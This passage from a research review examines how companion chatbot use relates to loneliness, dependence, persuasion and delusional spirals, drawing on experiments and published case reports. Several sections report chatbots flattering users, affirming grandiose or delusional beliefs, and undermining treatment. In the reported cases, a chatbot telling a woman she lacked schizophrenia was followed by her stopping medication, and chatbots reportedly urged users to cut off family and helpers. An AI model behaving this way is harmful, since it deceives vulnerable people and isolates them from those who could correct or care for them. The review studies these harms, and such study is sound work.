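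Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Social network size and problematic use were among the factors that did. Two people who both chat for an hour a day could therefore differ greatly in how lonely they are, depending on whether they can stop and how many other people they have to talk to.

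Experiments can separate cause from consequence better if they randomise the right thing. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The MIT and OpenAI researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

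Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, as the researchers acknowledge. People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it than others who had started at the same level. But average daily use ranged from 1 to 28 minutes, and participants chose how long to talk, so someone whose month was going badly may have talked longer for that reason.

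The random assignment of topics is more informative. At equal daily use, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics. The differences were tiny, with regression coefficients of 0.03 for loneliness and −0.06 for dependence, and they are not quite a clean experimental result because the topic influenced how long people talked. Even so, using dependence as a stand-in for loneliness would have led to the wrong conclusion here.

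Dependence in this experiment meant feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it. A person can feel that way and still not believe what the chatbot tells them about an election. Trust might connect dependence to persuasion. People who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it, and people who trusted AI more also changed their minds more in the debunking experiments by Costello and colleagues. But Fang and colleagues did not try to persuade anyone, so their data can't show whether the participants who became dependent were also easier to persuade.

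Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked one group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. At the end, the chatbot group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that the chatbot group also spent less time in person with friends and family. Yet participants in the chatbot group rated their conversations as pleasant.

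This is the best evidence so far that chatbot use can weaken ties, because the researchers assigned the conversations at random. The damage may still have been small. According to their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), the researchers wanted a sample big enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, which would put about 52% of the chatbot group above the control group's median for loneliness.

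It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the AI. The control group had no daily task, so people may have become lonelier from thinking about their personal problems every day, which a diary could also encourage. Fréget suggested to Fortune that a conversation with an AI might sometimes reinforce a grievance and leave someone less inclined to go out or call a friend. The researchers did not read the conversations, so they can't check this.

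UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes another experiment, which did use a diary for comparison. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and their colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted another new student they didn't know, some texted Sam, a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026).

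Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students were in a better mood after chatting with it than after writing in their journals. But chatting with Sam did not reduce loneliness more than journaling did. When the study ended, those who had been texting another student were the most likely to continue. This suggests that a new acquaintance can compete with a chatbot for someone's time, which supports the idea that company reduces chatbot use.

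Students who texted the chatbot did not become lonelier than the journal group, but the experiment was too small to contradict the French result. With roughly 100 students in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for students' initial loneliness, and would almost certainly have missed an effect of 0.06. Students also have plenty of chances to meet people, and Dunn suggests that chatbots might do more for someone who has few, such as an isolated older person.

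### Flattery and the effort of talking to friends

If people stop telling their friends things, a chatbot could weaken the protection those friends offer even if they spend just as much time together. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of this. In one experiment, 592 people described a personal problem and named someone they would normally ask about it. They then discussed the problem with a chatbot that either flattered them by endorsing their views or stayed neutral.

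People who had talked to the flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to make their friend, partner or relative understand (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations). They were also more inclined to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 60% of the people in the flattering group would be above the neutral group's median on the second measure.

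This feeling could stop someone from sharing a false belief with people who might correct it. If the man with the election claim has spent an hour with a chatbot that praised his reasoning, he may not want to discuss the claim again at dinner the next day. His friends then can't respond to it, even though he sees them as often as before. However, the experiment concerned personal problems, and it measured what people expected from the next conversation rather than whether they had it.

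In a three-week experiment, researchers assigned 1,364 people to either no chatbot or 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging one. Those with the flattering chatbot became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent no less time with other people. This doesn't contradict Fréget and colleagues, who compared daily chatbot use with carrying on as usual, because comparing flattering and neutral chatbots wouldn't show whether both keep people at home.

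Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the strength of people's existing social networks did not moderate any of the main outcomes, including how far they came to prefer the chatbot's advice. This is one of the few tests in a long chatbot experiment of how embedded a person is, rather than how embedded a belief is. But it had little chance of detecting modest protection, because the flattering chatbot's average effect on that preference was 0.19 standard deviations and only just statistically significant. The researchers could easily have missed it if the effect was half as large among people with strong networks.

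The experiment also came close to measuring persuasion. After each conversation, participants rated how certain they were of their own view and whether they meant to act on the chatbot's advice. Those with the flattering chatbot were more inclined to act on its advice than those with the neutral one, but no more certain of their view. They were more certain than participants whose chatbot had challenged them. A flattering chatbot mostly supports the view a person already holds, so it could do harm without changing anyone's position.

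### What the long studies measured

| Study | Loneliness or contact with people | Use of the chatbot or dependence on it | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folk and Dunn | Emotional isolation, social connection | Frequency of social use | Not measured |
| Fang and colleagues | Loneliness, socialising | Emotional dependence, problematic use, daily minutes | Not measured |
| Fréget and colleagues | Loneliness, meals alone, time with friends and family | Frequency of use | Not measured |
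| Li and colleagues | Loneliness | Whether people kept going afterwards | Not measured |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Satisfaction with social interactions, time with others | Preference for the chatbot's advice | Certainty and intention to act, but no change towards an assigned position |

We therefore can't infer from these studies that lonely people are easier for a chatbot to persuade, or that people become easier to persuade when chatbots make them lonelier. Kalla's eight-week experiment, which measured persuasion, ran longer than most of these trials. Adding a loneliness questionnaire at the start of such an experiment, and a count of evenings spent with other people, would take little extra work and would directly test whether lonely people are easier to persuade.

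### Beliefs that develop over long conversations

In most persuasion experiments, researchers choose a position and the chatbot argues for it. The cases that worry psychiatrists usually begin with the user's own idea, such as that they have made a great scientific discovery. The chatbot agrees and elaborates, sometimes over thousands of messages, and the user develops a delusion, a belief that contrary evidence doesn't change.

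In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, according to themselves or their families. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. The model labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking, and 37.5% of the chatbots' messages as attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message in which either side expressed romantic interest than after other messages, but this may be because people who were already absorbed were more likely to write such messages.

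The logs show what a chatbot said as a belief developed, but not whether it caused the belief. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so they could not compare these users with heavy users who received the same flattery and came to no harm. They also knew little about the users' lives. They labelled messages in which someone felt alone or alienated, but a person with a large family can sometimes write such a message too. Only four of the 19 users gave even basic information such as their age.

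A mathematical model suggests that even people who reason well can fall into delusional spirals with a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who updates beliefs perfectly in response to evidence while talking to a chatbot that tends to agree. Restricting the chatbot to facts made delusional spirals less common in the model but did not eliminate them, because selected true facts can still mislead, as in the experiments on conspiracy theories.

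A friend could help by bringing up facts not chosen to please the user. Similarly, Moore and colleagues describe other people's reactions as a form of "reality-testing" that a flattering chatbot doesn't provide. This would work only if the person tells a friend about the idea and still listens to the answer, and the published cases suggest that either step can fail.

### Friends and relatives in the published cases

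The man in the most detailed case report was not isolated. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a British patient in his 30s who took large amounts of psychedelic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the following week he slept very little and talked at length with ChatGPT, which affirmed his belief that he was having a spiritual awakening. His partner and a friend were worried by his behaviour and went with him to hospital.

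He said he had started to ignore all advice from his family, friends and doctors. When he asked the chatbot why he was in hospital, it told him he was in "a space that's too vast for most people to hold", which gave him a reason to dismiss other people's alarm as a failure to understand him. He also turned down an antipsychotic drug at first, citing the chatbot's advice.

So the people close to him got him to a doctor within about a week, though they didn't prevent the delusion or talk him out of it. His family restricted his access to a laptop, and the hospital's care plan banned ChatGPT. He improved over the next two weeks, but by then he had also taken medication, slept and stopped using drugs, so we can't tell how much the ban helped. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs a more likely cause of the episode than the chatbot.

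*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes another case in which parents intervened, bringing a 13-year-old girl to hospital after a week of total insomnia, confusion and strange behaviour. When they confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages with a chatbot from the previous three months, in which it had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and cold symptoms, and doctors investigated physical causes, so it is unclear how much the chatbot contributed. Her parents had noticed the change in her behaviour, but apparently had not known what she and the chatbot were discussing.

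People's circumstances also vary in other cases. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) summarises cases from news reports and lawsuits, including what was known about each person beforehand. It describes one person with schizophrenia as socially isolated, with a history of bullying. A man with no reported history of mental illness was emotionally fragile after a breakup. A relative reported that a woman had stopped taking her schizophrenia medication after a chatbot told her she didn't have the illness, and her family could only prepare for a relapse.

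In some of these cases, the chatbot reportedly turned people against those who might have helped. It advised the man with the recent breakup to cut all social ties, and encouraged a person with bipolar disorder to cut off helpers. Someone who follows such advice looks isolated by the time a journalist or doctor hears about the case, even if they weren't isolated before.

The same problem affects the largest collection of reports. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Users sent 95 of the accounts, and relatives, partners and others who knew them sent the other 90. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts clearly described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Pairs of raters agreed only moderately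 on whether delusions were present.

Isolation appeared in 30.5% of the users' own accounts and 84.4% of accounts by other people. Morrin and colleagues recorded isolation as an outcome, so neither figure measures how many people were isolated before they started using a chatbot. Companionship was the most common reason for use, which suggests that some already lacked company. Psychosis can also make people withdraw, whether or not they use a chatbot.

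The two figures may differ because the form for relatives and others included a direct question about whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships. A relative may also notice a withdrawal that the person doesn't see or doesn't mind, and people may be more likely to report someone else's case when it is severe.

### Which cases become known

Published cases are not a random sample of chatbot users, or even of users who develop delusions. Somebody has to notice the episode, connect it with a chatbot and contact a doctor, journalist, lawyer or support group. Each of the 90 accounts from other people came from someone who knew the user and cared enough to fill in a form. Users with nobody close to them can appear in such a collection only by reporting their own case, which is hard if they don't realise anything is wrong.

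Suppose, for example, that 10 of 100,000 well-connected users and 20 of 100,000 isolated users develop a delusion in a year. If half of the cases among connected users become known, but only a tenth of those among isolated users, published reports would include five connected people and two isolated people. Readers would conclude that isolation offers some protection, even though it doubles the risk in this example.

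Lawsuits have a similar bias. Moore and colleagues mention seven that two legal groups filed against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. When the user has died, a surviving relative generally has to bring the case. A complaint also gives only one side's account, and lawyers who want to show that a chatbot isolated someone have little reason to emphasize how isolated that person already was.

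The collections also overlap. Some of the 19 chat logs came through the Human Line Project, which also gathered the 185 accounts and the almost 300 cases that Chandra and colleagues cite. The man with the recent breakup in *Lost in Delusion* is evidently Eugene Torres, the accountant whose story Chandra and colleagues use to introduce the problem. Several papers that seem to confirm each other may therefore describe some of the same people.

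Chatbots are also so widely used that many people will have a psychotic episode during a period when they happen to be using one. OpenAI's automated analysis, cited by Shah and Morrin, found signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people. We can't tell from that figure how many would have been ill anyway, or how many lived alone. Research with comparison groups has barely begun. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI-related psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users.

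Published cases include times when friends and family failed or stepped in late, but leave out most of the times when they succeeded early. If someone tells his sister on the first evening that a chatbot has called him a genius, and she talks him out of believing it, researchers may never hear about it.

To find out how much friends matter, researchers could interview everyone who arrives at a group of clinics with a first episode of psychosis, and healthy people of the same age and background. They would ask both groups about their friendships and chatbot use in the months before the illness began, and check the answers against chat logs and relatives' accounts. If friends protect people, heavy chatbot use should be more strongly associated with psychosis among those who already had few friends.
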